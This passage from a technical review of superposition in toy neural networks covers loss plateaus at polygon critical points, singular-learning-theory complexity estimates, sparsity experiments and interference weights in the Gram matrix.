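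### Jumps in feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues describe two observations of training that they found striking. They call this discussion "a brief detour" from their main subject and write that they could not investigate training in the detail it deserved.

The first comes from a network with many equally important and equally sparse features. The plot follows one model, selected from those whose features all ended in antipodal pairs, and shows each feature's dimensionality (the fraction of a hidden dimension it occupies) over the course of training. Some features jumped between values and swapped places instead of moving smoothly to 1/2. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

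A simple example shows why several features would have to move at once. Suppose six features share three dimensions, with five arranged as a pentagon and one in a dimension of its own. Their dimensionalities are 2/5 for the five and 1 for the other, which add up to 3. Rearranging them as three antipodal pairs gives all six a dimensionality of 1/2, and the total is still 3. Five lines in the plot would rise while one fell. The change would also remove the positive overlaps between neighbors in the pentagon, which would lower the loss on inputs with one active feature. (This example illustrates the arithmetic and does not come from their run.)

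This run led Elhage and colleagues to suspect that seemingly smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps. The hypothesis is reasonable, but one selected model is weak evidence for it. Testing it would require recording many runs and checking how much of the total fall in loss occurs during jumps. Researchers would also need the direction lengths to tell whether a jump involves features that the network has stored, because with twice as many features as dimensions, even random starting directions have an average dimensionality of about 1/3.

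### From two bundles to an octahedron

The second observation comes from a network that Elhage and colleagues trained on correlated features. It had six features and three hidden dimensions, so they could plot each feature direction as a point in space. The features formed two sets of three. Those in a set were always active or zero together, but their active values varied independently. The loss curve had several distinct stages, and each corresponded to a simple geometric change in how the points were arranged.

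The run ended with an octahedron, in which the six directions point both ways along three perpendicular axes. Each antipodal pair consisted of one feature from each set. The final G has 1s on the diagonal, −1 in the entries for each antipodal pair, and zeros everywhere else. This arrangement suits the data because features in the same set, which are always active together, are perpendicular and do not interfere. Interference occurs only when both sets are active, whereas pairs within a set would interfere every time that set was active.

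Elhage and colleagues explain the early stages of training as a move from a linear PCA solution to a better non-linear one. They cite an earlier theorem that two-layer networks initially learn a linear approximation to their task. Their data do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but they think the same mechanism probably applies.

The linear derivation suggests that the three directions in a set should first form a tight bundle, which appears in G as a three-by-three block with every entry near 1/3. If each set is active with probability p, the sum of its three features corresponds to a component of the data with variance 5p/6 − 3p²/4, while the differences between the features have variance p/12. At p = 0.1, the common component therefore grows about nine times as fast, so the differences have only roughly doubled by the time it has grown a thousandfold. The bundle then has to split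 before the network can distinguish the three features. Elhage and colleagues note that the splitting resembles an earlier finding about networks trained on hierarchical sets of features.

In other runs, the network sometimes went directly into an antiprism (two triangles facing each other, one twisted relative to the other) and sometimes organized its features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues suppose that this depends on which arrangement the network is closest to after the early stages. They describe the octahedron as a strong attractor, but do not report what fraction of runs reached it or how many runs took each route. They plot only one run for each of the two phenomena, so their results show that such changes can happen but not how common they are.

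### Does superposition speed up training?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, measured how fast the loss falls with and without a narrow hidden layer, instead of tracking individual features. (They are a different team from the Chen, Lau and colleagues who calculated the polygon solutions.) They described the middle part of training by a power law, in which the loss above a constant floor falls in proportion to t^(−α). Ten times as much training reduces this part of the loss by 90% if α = 1, but by only about 19% if α = 0.09.

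Their inputs had N = 1,024 sparse features, with one active on average. The features became rarer in proportion to i^(−a), where i is the feature's rank. A fixed "teacher" multiplied each feature by i^(−b), and a "student" network learned to reproduce the result. When b is zero, the student only has to copy its input, as the toy autoencoder does. The student computed

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + bias)

Here W compresses the 1,024 features to K dimensions. In the main experiments, W was a fixed random matrix whose directions all had length 1. Training changed only the biases and the K-by-K matrix B in the middle.

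For comparison, they removed the bottleneck by setting K = N and W to the identity matrix, and they also left out the biases and the ReLU. This version learns each feature separately, the most common first. They derived the exponent

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

and measurements agreed with it. In one snapshot, this network had learned only about 400 of the 1,024 features, while the rest were still near their starting values.

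With K at 128, 256 or 512, the measured exponent was about 1 for all tested values of a and b. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the formula without superposition gives 0.09, so the reported speed-up is more than tenfold. This is an extreme case, since the formula gives 0.5 at a = 2 and b = 0, and at b = 0.5 it gives exactly 1 for every a, so the exponents no longer differ. The narrow network also stops improving at a higher loss because it cannot reproduce all the features perfectly, while the full-width network can in principle reach zero loss.

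Chen and colleagues attribute the faster learning to mixing. Each entry of B affects many features, common and rare, so the network learns them all at similar rates instead of learning the rare ones last. Their per-feature loss plots support this. But the comparison changes the hidden width, the random mixing, the biases and the ReLU together. They report that the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and biases, which the baseline lacks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. They also do not derive why the exponent is close to 1. Shi and colleagues caution that the result depends on the assumptions of its model.

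Those assumptions differ from the autoencoder's in ways that affect a plot of G. In the main experiments, the feature directions are random and fixed, so WᵀW stays constant and features cannot lengthen, disappear or form pairs and polygons. Training instead changes WᵀBW, which determines how each feature affects each output. Early growth also differs. In the autoencoder, W appears twice, so a direction grows in proportion to its current length and starts slowly. In the full-width student, B appears only once, and each feature learns fastest at the start.

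Chen and colleagues also trained the compressing and reconstructing matrices, as separate matrices, along with B. At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The loss was around 0.01, which was lower than with fixed matrices by around 0.001. The exponent therefore doesn't require frozen directions, at least for this one setting of the data. It is not yet known whether it also holds for the standard autoencoder, which has tied weights and no matrix B.

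## Why does the loss fall in steps, and where do runs get stuck?

Sudden drops in the loss are easiest to explain in a network so small that we can list the places where training might pause. Chen and colleagues, who calculated the polygon solutions in 2023, made such a list for six features and two hidden dimensions. As before, exactly one feature is active on each input, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

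### Polygons as critical points

A critical point is a setting of the weights and biases at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent slows down near one because its steps are proportional to the gradient, so the loss curve plateaus.

Regular polygons are critical points largely because of their symmetry. Each corner has matching neighbors on both sides, so the sideways parts of its gradient cancel. The remaining parameters are the length and the bias, which all the corners share. At the right pair of values, a small change in either has no first-order effect on the loss. Chen and colleagues proved this for polygons with four to eight corners, which they call k-gons.

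A network with six features can also stop at a square or a pentagon and drop the rest. As described earlier, a dropped feature's bias can be either negative or equal to the feature's average value, which is 1/12 here. Chen and colleagues label each case with the number of corners followed by signs:

- A plus stands for a dropped feature whose bias equals its average value.
- A minus stands for a corner that is dead because its bias is strongly negative.

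4⁺⁺⁻ is a square with one dead corner, and the model outputs the average value of each of the two dropped features. Chen and colleagues found dead corners only in squares. They list 18 kinds of critical point: 15 squares, two pentagons and the hexagon.

A feature whose output is always zero adds 1/18 to the loss, because it is active on one input in six and its squared value then averages 1/3. The plain square drops two features, so its loss is 2/18, or 0.111. Each plus on a square lowers its loss by 1/144.

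| Label | Features the network can output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | 3 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.111 |
| 4⁺ | 4 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0687 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | 0.0618 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0482 |

### The plateaus that gradient descent visited

Chen and colleagues tested whether training stops at these points by starting runs at a square with random noise added (standard deviation 0.01). They trained on 1,000 sampled inputs for 4,500 passes in batches of 20, or 225,000 steps. They chose this starting point so that runs would soon reach high-loss critical points and the jumps would be easier to see.

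They also started 400 runs from a wider range of weights, which they sampled from a probability distribution described below, and trained them for 5,000 passes. In both experiments, the plateaus in the loss matched points on the list. These are the sequences they report, with the loss calculated for each plateau:

| Sequence | Loss on each plateau |
|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
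| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271, 0.222 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.208, 0.160, 0.111 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 0.153, 0.104, 0.069, 0.062 |

Each step from one square to another removes one plus and one minus. A dropped feature whose bias was at its average takes the place of a dead corner, and the dead feature becomes an ordinary dropped one. The network can then output one more feature, and the loss falls by 7/144, or about 0.049.

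The loss formula suggests why this happens. A feature with a plus has a positive output on every input, although the output should usually be zero. If its direction grows toward the empty corner, it becomes opposite to one of the three working features and stays at right angles to the other two. Its output then falls when the opposite feature is active, which reduces the error. The dead feature can resist this push if its own direction still points at the empty corner, and it cancels the push exactly if its length is 1. (Chen and colleagues allow the dead direction other lengths, but the gradient is then not quite zero.)

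In the step from 4⁺ to 5, the feature marked by the plus becomes a new corner, and the square rearranges into a pentagon. In the step from 5 to 5⁺, the sixth feature's bias rises from a negative value to the feature's average value. This step can occur only if some input makes the sixth output positive, because a bias receives no gradient while its output is zero.

Most of the runs that started near a square never jumped. Chen and colleagues used 30 seeds and, besides their main example, plot all seven runs that jumped. None of the seven reached the hexagon. Three ended at a pentagon, two at a plain square, one at a square with one dead corner and one at a square with two dead corners. Their final losses therefore ranged from about 0.069 to 0.222.

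### Why the pentagon is a trap

If the dead sixth feature in the plain pentagon has a short enough direction, its gradient is zero on every input, not just on average, so random variation between batches doesn't move it.

Runs get stuck at the 5⁺ pentagon for a different reason. Chen and colleagues calculated that the loss around it curves upward in every direction except rotation, which leaves the loss unchanged. The pentagon is therefore a local minimum, and gradient descent with small steps has no downhill path from it to the hexagon, whose loss is 22% lower.

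This limits how much of the staircase the usual account of plateaus can explain. In that account, training passes near a series of saddles, which are critical points from which the loss falls in at least one direction. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes how a network that starts with tiny weights stays near the saddle at zero until its weights line up with an "escape direction". The weights then grow quickly and the loss drops. If the network is still too simple to fit the data, it may approach another saddle with a lower loss. The paper's theorems cover only the first escape, and the rest of the sequence is a conjecture.

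The autoencoder has a similar saddle where all feature directions have length zero and every bias equals its feature's average. For the six-feature data, the loss there is 0.292. The autoencoder escapes this saddle in the linear phase described in the previous section.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long such an escape takes. The answer depends on how many layers start with small weights, of size ε:

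- With one small layer, the time does not depend on ε.
- With two, it grows in proportion to log(1/ε).
- With r small layers, where r is at least 3, it grows in proportion to ε^−(r−2).

The autoencoder uses W twice, so it should behave like a network with two small layers. The growth curves derived earlier are consistent with this. With p = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, making the starting directions ten times shorter delays the most important feature by about 1,900 steps, and making them a hundred times shorter delays it by about 3,700. Rawal and DeWeese's proof requires smooth activation functions and a single output, so it applies to the autoencoder only by analogy.

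They also show that several components of a target can leave the saddle together when there is only one output. Small starting weights therefore do not guarantee that the loss falls in steps. Equally important features also grow together in the autoencoder's linear phase.

A network that trains repeatedly on the same small dataset can also keep changing after its loss curve looks flat. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) followed a minimal network through two million steps of gradient descent on 100 samples. The network paused on a plateau, moved slowly through nearly optimal settings and finally left them for a solution that overfitted the data.

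### Measuring the complexity of each plateau

Chen and colleagues also asked whether training reaches simpler solutions before more complex ones. They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings produce the same outputs.

In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters raises the loss. The six-feature network has 18 parameters: 12 weights and six biases. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions, so λ = 8.5. In the plain pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and bias can also change within limits without affecting the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. In the 5⁺ pentagon, the sixth feature's weights must both be zero and its bias must be 1/12, which restores the count to 17 and λ to 8.5.

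This count does not work for squares. Neighboring features in a square are at right angles and the biases of its working corners are exactly zero, so the slightest change can switch an output on or off. The loss therefore curves differently on different sides of the point, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ for squares instead.

The estimate comes from a random walk that starts at the network's current weights. Each step combines a gradient step, random noise and a pull back toward the start. If many directions are flat, the walk can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

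λ̂ = n × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start) / log n

where n is the number of training inputs and log is the natural logarithm.

In Chen and colleagues' plots, each fall in the loss came with a rise in λ̂, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Dead features account for much of the rise. A dead feature's direction and bias can vary somewhat without changing the loss, but once the feature starts working, the loss depends on their exact values.

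### The free-energy argument

Singular learning theory predicts a similar order when the amount of data changes. In Bayesian statistics, we start with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and update it using n samples. The result, called the posterior, gives more probability to settings that fit the data well. The 400 starting points above came from the posterior for n = 100.

To compare two polygons, we add up the posterior probability of all the settings near each one. A region can have a high total because its loss is low or because it contains many settings with nearly the same loss. The free energy of a region, F, is the negative logarithm of this total (apart from a constant that is the same for all regions), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n, it is approximately

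F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

where L is the loss at the critical point, λ is its local learning coefficient and c is a constant that depends mainly on the prior. The first term grows faster than the second. With little data, a simple region can therefore win despite a higher loss, while with enough data, the region with the lower loss always wins.

For the constant, Chen and colleagues used half the sum of the squared weights and biases, because their prior favored small parameters. It is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, whose directions are longer. The formula then gives:

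| Samples n | Free energy of the pentagon | Free energy of the hexagon | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64.2 | 69.3 | Pentagon |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | Hexagon |

The predicted switch is at 601 samples. The constants matter here, because without them it would be at about 445.

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing samples from the posterior, with ten datasets for each value of n. They classified each sample by how many corners and positive biases it had. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700, close to the prediction. Below about n = 400, the classification became unreliable because many posterior samples were not close to any known critical point.

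This is good evidence for the formula in this network, but it concerns a probability distribution, not a training run. With more data, even the sampler did not move easily between polygons. In an example with 4,000 inputs, most of its six random walks started near the 5⁺ pentagon and rarely left, although the hexagon was far more probable with that much data.

### Does the Bayesian switch explain the jumps in training?

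Chen and colleagues proposed that whenever training jumps from one critical point to another, the posterior also switches between the same two points at some number of samples. They call this the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis." For the jump from 4⁺ to 5, for example, the formula predicts a switch at about 380 samples.

If we ignore the constants, a switch to a solution with a lower loss requires a higher λ. According to the estimates, all the observed jumps meet this condition. When Chen and colleagues included the constants, the analysis still supported most of the jumps but was inconclusive for two, from 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁺⁻⁻ and from 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ to 4⁻⁻. The predicted switches for these two occur at such small sample sizes that the formula may not hold.

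The matching staircases support the hypothesis less strongly than they appear to. Jumps in training lower the loss, and the lower-loss points on this list generally have higher coefficients, so almost any downward jump would agree with the hypothesis. A more demanding test would need a network with several low-loss solutions that are also simpler than the higher-loss ones.

The hypothesis also cannot predict which jumps will occur in training. The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest one in the posterior, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in gradient descent. They point out that this does not contradict the hypothesis, which claims only that jumps in training have counterparts in the posterior, and that the jump may be very unlikely at each step. The dead sixth feature gives a more specific reason. Gradient descent needs a path from one region to another, whereas the relative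 probability of two regions in the posterior does not depend on how far apart they are.

The number of training steps does not play the role of the number of samples. By the free-energy formula, the posterior favors 5 over 5⁺ until there are about 1,600 samples. Yet with a training set of only 1,000, gradient descent moved from 5 to 5⁺, which has lower loss but greater complexity.

### How reliable are the complexity estimates?

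Some of Chen and colleagues' estimates of λ were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. They traced this to random walks that moved from a high-loss square into a lower-loss region. Much smaller steps fixed the problem when they analyzed individual critical points, but they had to choose the step sizes by hand and discard walks that escaped. They used the same settings throughout training because they could not know in advance which critical points a run would visit. They therefore trust the order of the estimates more than the values.

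Other work supports this caution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated one trained model's coefficient many times, changing only the random walk's settings. The estimate changed steadily with the strength of the pull toward the starting weights, so estimates can be compared only if they use the same settings. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several kinds of random walk on deep linear networks, for which the correct coefficients can be calculated. Walks that adapt their step size to each parameter were the most accurate.

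The estimated coefficient can also fall as the loss falls. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) trained a network with six features and two hidden dimensions using the Adam optimizer. Between step 0 and the main transition, at around step 250, the loss fell from 0.0013 to 0.0008 and the estimated coefficient fell from 0.243 to 0.075. This doesn't directly contradict the records in which the coefficient rises, because the first measurement came before the network had reached any plateau. The data also differed, with unequal importances and about 99.4% of inputs all zeros.

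### Four thousand runs at different sparsity levels

Neubauer and Assis studied how initialization and sparsity affect the outcome in their networks with six on/off features and two hidden dimensions. At least one feature was on in every input, and each of the others was off with probability S. They trained 200 seeds for each combination of ten sparsity levels and two kinds of initialization, or 4,000 runs in all. Each run made 20,000 passes through 1,024 training inputs.

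Some runs started from the hexagon that is perfect when exactly one feature is on. The others started from a square with random noise added, which the paper calls a random start. Because both starts are based on polygons, neither shows what happens from the small random weights used in ordinary training.

The best solutions changed with sparsity:

| Sparsity S | Average number of features on | Lowest-loss solutions |
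|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Hexagons |
| 0.938 | 1.3 | A pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | 1.5 | Pentagons and squares |
| 0.811 | 1.9 | Various squares |
| 0.671 | 2.6 | Triangles and squares, with up to two negative biases |
| 0.426 | 3.9 | Polygons with only positive biases |

The hexagon stops being the best solution when inputs with two or more active features become common enough. Such inputs make up about 17% of all inputs at S = 0.964 and 27% at S = 0.938. At S = 0.892, the losses varied more among networks of the same shape than between pentagons and squares, so the shape is a poor guide to how good a solution is.

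Neubauer and Assis describe the best solutions for S = 0.426 as pentagons in one part of their paper and as hexagons in another. They also found a triangle that did nearly as well, which used one hidden dimension for a single feature and the second for the other five. Networks seemed to get stuck at this solution when one of their biases started out large.

At the highest sparsity levels, runs from random starts rarely found the hexagon. Many ended with one or more dead features, which Neubauer and Assis consider the main reason these runs had higher losses on average. At S = 0.993, the worst of the 200 runs kept a square arrangement throughout, and the best reached only a pentagon with one feature dropped. Other runs that started from the hexagon showed that training could keep a better solution, but it could not find one from these squares.

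The step size also matters. Neubauer and Assis used 0.005, but a few extra runs suggested that networks would have reached hexagons more often with 0.05. A larger step can carry a network over a small rise in the loss, but it cannot help a feature whose gradient is exactly zero. They did not repeat the full experiment with the larger step, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Starting from the hexagon helped even on denser data, where the hexagon was no longer the best solution. These runs usually ended close to the lowest loss found for that sparsity, perhaps because all six features were represented from the start. At S = 0.426, however, they settled at two separate loss levels, around 0.15 and 0.25, so starting from the hexagon did not always lead to the lowest loss.

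Neubauer and Assis also found that solutions with lower loss tended to have higher estimated coefficients, though they warn that these estimates are comparable only within one sparsity level. They describe the project as unfinished, but its large number of seeds makes it the best evidence here on how often runs get stuck.

### One feature's starting weights, and the choice of optimizer

*Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a post by the independent researcher Shreyans Jain, shows most clearly that a single feature's start matters. Jain trained networks with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions. Some seeds gave pentagons and others hexagons. In a pentagon run, one feature started with a high loss, and its gradient stayed very small throughout training.

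Jain then took the starting weights of the pentagon run and replaced only that feature's weights with those from a hexagon run. The new run ended as a hexagon. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between starts and outcomes, because the other starting weights stayed the same. But it comes from one pair of seeds, so it does not show how often such a change would work.

Jain's post describes the unlearned feature as stuck at a saddle point. A dead output or a local minimum would look much the same in a plot of gradients, and Chen and colleagues' calculations suggest that these are at least as likely. Jain also uses several simplifications to derive that the pentagon is the best arrangement for any number of features. But for six features that are active one at a time, the hexagon has a lower exact loss than the pentagon.

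Jain also compared four optimizers. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) left features unlearned and out of superposition at every setting Jain tried. Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which rescale each parameter's steps, produced superposition, reaching a pentagon or a hexagon depending on the combination of optimizer and seed. Chen and colleagues did reach pentagons with SGD, but their runs started close to a square and lasted 225,000 steps, so the failures in Jain's experiments may reflect slow progress from a less favorable start.

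An adaptive optimizer such as Adam can speed up learning for a feature whose gradient is small, but it can't revive one whose gradient is exactly zero. Runs that use Adam therefore still need their biases checked for dead features.

### What can we conclude from one final picture?

A run's final loss is an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss. If a six-feature run ends as a pentagon with a loss of 0.069, a hexagon could still have a lower loss. Researchers can check by calculating the hexagon's loss or starting a run from it. Runs that end with a dead feature are especially worth checking, because the network may have dropped that feature due to its starting weights rather than because storing it would have raised the loss.

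Repeating the run with different seeds helps, but less so when the best solution is rare. If 1% of seeds reach it, ten runs all miss it 90% of the time, and 200 runs all miss it 13% of the time. In one set of experiments, on the variant with a ReLU in the hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each plot and showed the one with the lowest loss. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues also trained several seeds and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

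Keeping the best run is a sensible way to find good solutions, but the resulting plots do not show what training usually produces. To show that, researchers need to report how many runs reached each loss level, as Neubauer and Assis did with their clusters of solutions.

Networks with two hidden dimensions may be unusually hard to train. Elhage and colleagues found them much harder to train than networks with three, and Henighan and colleagues report that results depended far less on the seed with more than three dimensions. Results hardly varied between seeds in the large networks of *Emergent phases of superposition*, so one run is a good guide to the loss that training reaches there, although a better solution may still exist.

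Even in these large networks, a blank row in one run's Gram matrix does not mean that the feature is less useful than the others. Relabeling identical features does not change the loss, so when the network is too narrow to store them all, a run with another seed can drop a different set and reach the same loss.

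## Which overlaps in the Gram matrix affect the output?

A small off-diagonal entry in G can cause errors on many inputs even when larger entries cause none. For example, in the best pentagon for inputs with one active feature, all the leakage comes from the two entries of 0.42 in each row. The two entries of −1.11 are larger in magnitude but have no effect.

Negative entries increase the loss somewhat when two features can be active together. In the standard data, if output i has a diagonal entry of 1 and a bias of zero, a positive entry G_ij = c adds pc²/3 to the loss. An entry of −1 adds p²/6, because it affects the output only when both features are active. At p = 0.01, a positive entry of 0.1 therefore adds twice as much loss as an entry of −1.

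The bias can make the positive entry useful. With a bias of −0.1, an entry of 0.1 no longer affects output i when feature j is active alone. When both features are active, the bias makes output i too low and the entry partly offsets this, reducing the squared error on those inputs by about two-thirds.

### Removing one entry at a time

We can measure the effect of an entry of G by setting it to zero and seeing how the loss changes. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) applies this test to the toy autoencoder. It treats G as a set of connections, in which G_ij connects input feature j to output i. Copying the input requires only the diagonal connections. The others, called interference weights in the paper, exist because features share dimensions. Removing a diagonal connection raises the loss, while removing an interference weight lowers it or makes little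 difference.

The interest in this came from language models, where researchers at Anthropic want to work out from the weights how features affect each other in general, not just on one example. If many of the connections are by-products of limited space, the researchers need a way to filter them out. The note is informal and asks readers to treat all its claims with "significant caveats and low confidence".

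The test evaluates a hypothetical full-size network with a separate weight for every pair of features. The autoencoder itself could not be changed in the same way, because with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, G has 10,000 entries but W has only 2,000. Changing W to remove one overlap would generally alter others.

Olah and colleagues trained a network of this size, with each feature active 2% of the time, and stopped early. They then trained a second network from a different seed and plotted each connection's weight in one network against its weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were independent between the two networks.

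The researchers had stopped training the toy networks early because the results at that point looked more like those from a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic study. When they trained the networks fully, the real weights agreed perfectly across seeds. The interference weights became more structured but still differed between seeds.

The copying task explains this pattern. It requires a positive diagonal entry for every stored feature, whatever the seed, but when all features have the same statistics, chance determines which of them end up close together. Comparing seeds is therefore a quick way to find candidates for real weights, but it can mislead. In a network too narrow to store every feature, a real weight may be present in one run and missing in another. And if one arrangement is clearly the best for the data, every run may converge on it, so the interference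 weights match too. Olah and colleagues encountered the latter problem when they tried to design a harder example.

They also looked at histograms of G in fully trained networks with equally important features. At p = 0.25, the entries clustered at the values expected for pentagons. At p = 0.001, there were no clean shapes, but interference did not exceed an upper limit. They do not explain the limit. One possible reason is that each output has a single bias, which can remove positive interference only up to a fixed size. Entries above that size would leak into the output, while shrinking the others further would bring little benefit.

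### When real and interference weights overlap in size

In the simple network, researchers could find most real weights by looking for large ones, but this is harder in language models. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) appeared to have real and interference weights of similar sizes.

To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated target:

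y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1)

The matrix A connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs, both divided into eight blocks of 16. Connections exist only within a block, where each has a 10% chance of being present and a random strength between 0 and 1. A therefore has about 205 connections out of a possible 16,384. Each input is active 30% of the time. The network had to approximate this target through 16 hidden dimensions, using separate matrices to compress and reconstruct. The product of those matrices, U, takes the place of G.

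In the trained network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. This shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is, because Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced it. They found no settings that kept all the properties they wanted once training had converged.

Testing every connection separately is also too expensive for a large model. Ten million features would have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore compared four cheaper scores, for which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give explicit formulas:

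| Heuristic | Score for the connection from feature j to output i |
|---|---|
| Size | U_ij |
| Expected attribution | U_ij × the average of x_j, counted as zero when output i is off |
| Target-weighted attribution | U_ij × the average of x_j, weighted by the value of output i |
| Frequency | How often feature j and output i are both on |

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They first measured what fraction of the real weights each heuristic found and how many interference weights it wrongly selected. They then gave more credit for finding the weights that mattered most to the loss, and considered those results much more promising. A heuristic can miss many minor real weights and still find most of the important ones.

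Arora and colleagues rebuilt the harder network and found two methods that did far better than all four heuristics. One uses gradients to estimate each weight's effect. The other learns a ranking of the weights by repeatedly keeping only the top-ranked ones and adjusting the ranking to lower the loss. Both came close to the removal test itself at finding the weights with the largest individual effects. But Arora and colleagues had to fix the compressing matrix at its starting values to reproduce the original results reliably. Their network therefore could not rearrange its feature directions, and the comparison may not hold for networks that can.

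Removing Gram matrix entries one at a time misses joint effects. Suppose two features each have an entry of 0.1 for the same output, whose bias is −0.15. If both features are active at 1, the output is 0.05 when it should be zero. Removing either entry eliminates the error, so each seems responsible for all of it, and adding their effects counts the same error twice. Entries of 0.3 and −0.3 might also come from two features that always have the same value. Their contributions cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged even though removing only one changes it.

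To account for joint effects, Arora and colleagues kept different numbers of top-ranked weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. With the learned ranking, some of these reduced networks had a lower loss than the full network, which is direct evidence that some of the discarded weights were increasing the loss.

Removing every interference weight does not necessarily make the network perfect, because the remaining weights and biases have adapted to the interference. In the best pentagon, 72% of the squared error would remain because it is in the active feature's own output.

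Olah and colleagues discuss a second definition that takes this into account, in which interference is the whole difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights of a full-size network. For the copying task, the ideal network has 1s on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere and no biases. The pentagon's diagonal entries of 1.37 would then include 0.37 of interference, although removing a diagonal entry would raise the loss.

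### Features that occur together, or never do

The examples so far mostly assume independent features. How often two features occur together can greatly change the loss from an overlap. The table gives the loss for two features in one hidden dimension, each active 10% of the time. The biases are zero, except that the output for a dropped feature is set to that feature's average value.

| How the features occur | Opposite directions (entry −1) | Merged (entry 0.5) | One feature dropped |
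|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Independently | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Never together | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 |

"Merged" is the blend described earlier, W = [0.71, 0.71], in which each output is the average of the two features. That average is a fairly good guess for both features when they always occur together. Opposite directions would preserve only the difference between them, which is much less useful. But if the features never occur together, opposite directions give a perfect copy. An entry of −1 can therefore be the best choice or the worst, depending on whether the features occur together, which G alone does not show.

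Elhage and colleagues studied such features mainly in networks with two hidden dimensions. They used correlated sets, whose features are always active together, as in the octahedron run, and anti-correlated sets, in which at most one feature is active at a time.

Elhage and colleagues observe that the network places correlated features at right angles if it can, which prevents interference when they occur together. If there isn't enough room, it places them close together, because positive overlap does less harm than negative overlap. With even less room, it merges them and stores only their shared component. Anti-correlated features tend to overlap, usually in opposite directions. These observations come from a few representative experiments, and Elhage and colleagues say they are far from a full theory of how unequal or correlated features are arranged.

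In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, the two directions in each pair gradually moved together until the network stored only their sum, as PCA would. If a pair is active half the time, dropping the difference between its two features loses only 20% of the pair's variation.

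A larger network with two sets of correlated features used superposition overall, but the features within each set were nearly at right angles. The octahedron has the same property. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do this too, researchers could study some types of input as though there were no superposition, because the features active on those inputs would barely overlap.

Olah and colleagues found a related pattern with two sets of 100 features, where each input activated two random features from one set and none from the other. Entries linking features from different sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. The two features in such a pair are never active together, so a negative entry between them can only lower an output that should be zero. This does no harm and may cancel positive interference from the other active feature.

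Correlations between features also make comparing seeds less reliable. Elhage and colleagues found that these correlations strongly influence which features share directions. Two networks trained on the same correlated data could therefore have similar interference weights, so agreement between seeds would not show that a connection is useful.

### Overlap that improves the copy

So far, the best outcome for correlated features has been to avoid interference or limit its cost. Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can also supply part of the correct answer. Write I_i for the total that output i receives from other features, and ε_i = x_i − x'_i for the error that remains. For a network without a ReLU, and with each feature measured relative to its average, rearranging the output formula gives

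I_i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

If the data vary along no more than m independent directions, a linear network with m hidden dimensions can copy them with zero error. When it does, the interference on feature i is (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i, the part of x_i that the feature's own signal does not provide.

Two features that always have the same value are the simplest example of an overlap that can be classified either way. With W = [0.71, 0.71], each output gets half its value from its own feature and half from the other. Removing the overlap would halve the output, so it counts as a real weight under the removal test. But a full-size network could copy each feature directly without any overlap, so the overlap counts as interference when W is compared with that network.

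Prieto and colleagues tested when a ReLU network uses overlap in this way. They generated 12 on/off features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. To create an input, they chose a point on the circle and made nearby features likely to be on. With the default settings they list, about four features are on at a time, and features on opposite sides of the circle are almost never on together.

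They varied the number of hidden dimensions, m:

- Below m = 6, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, much like a network without a ReLU.
- From m = 6 to m = 10, it used antipodal pairs.
- At m = 12, every feature had its own dimension and the circle disappeared from the weights.

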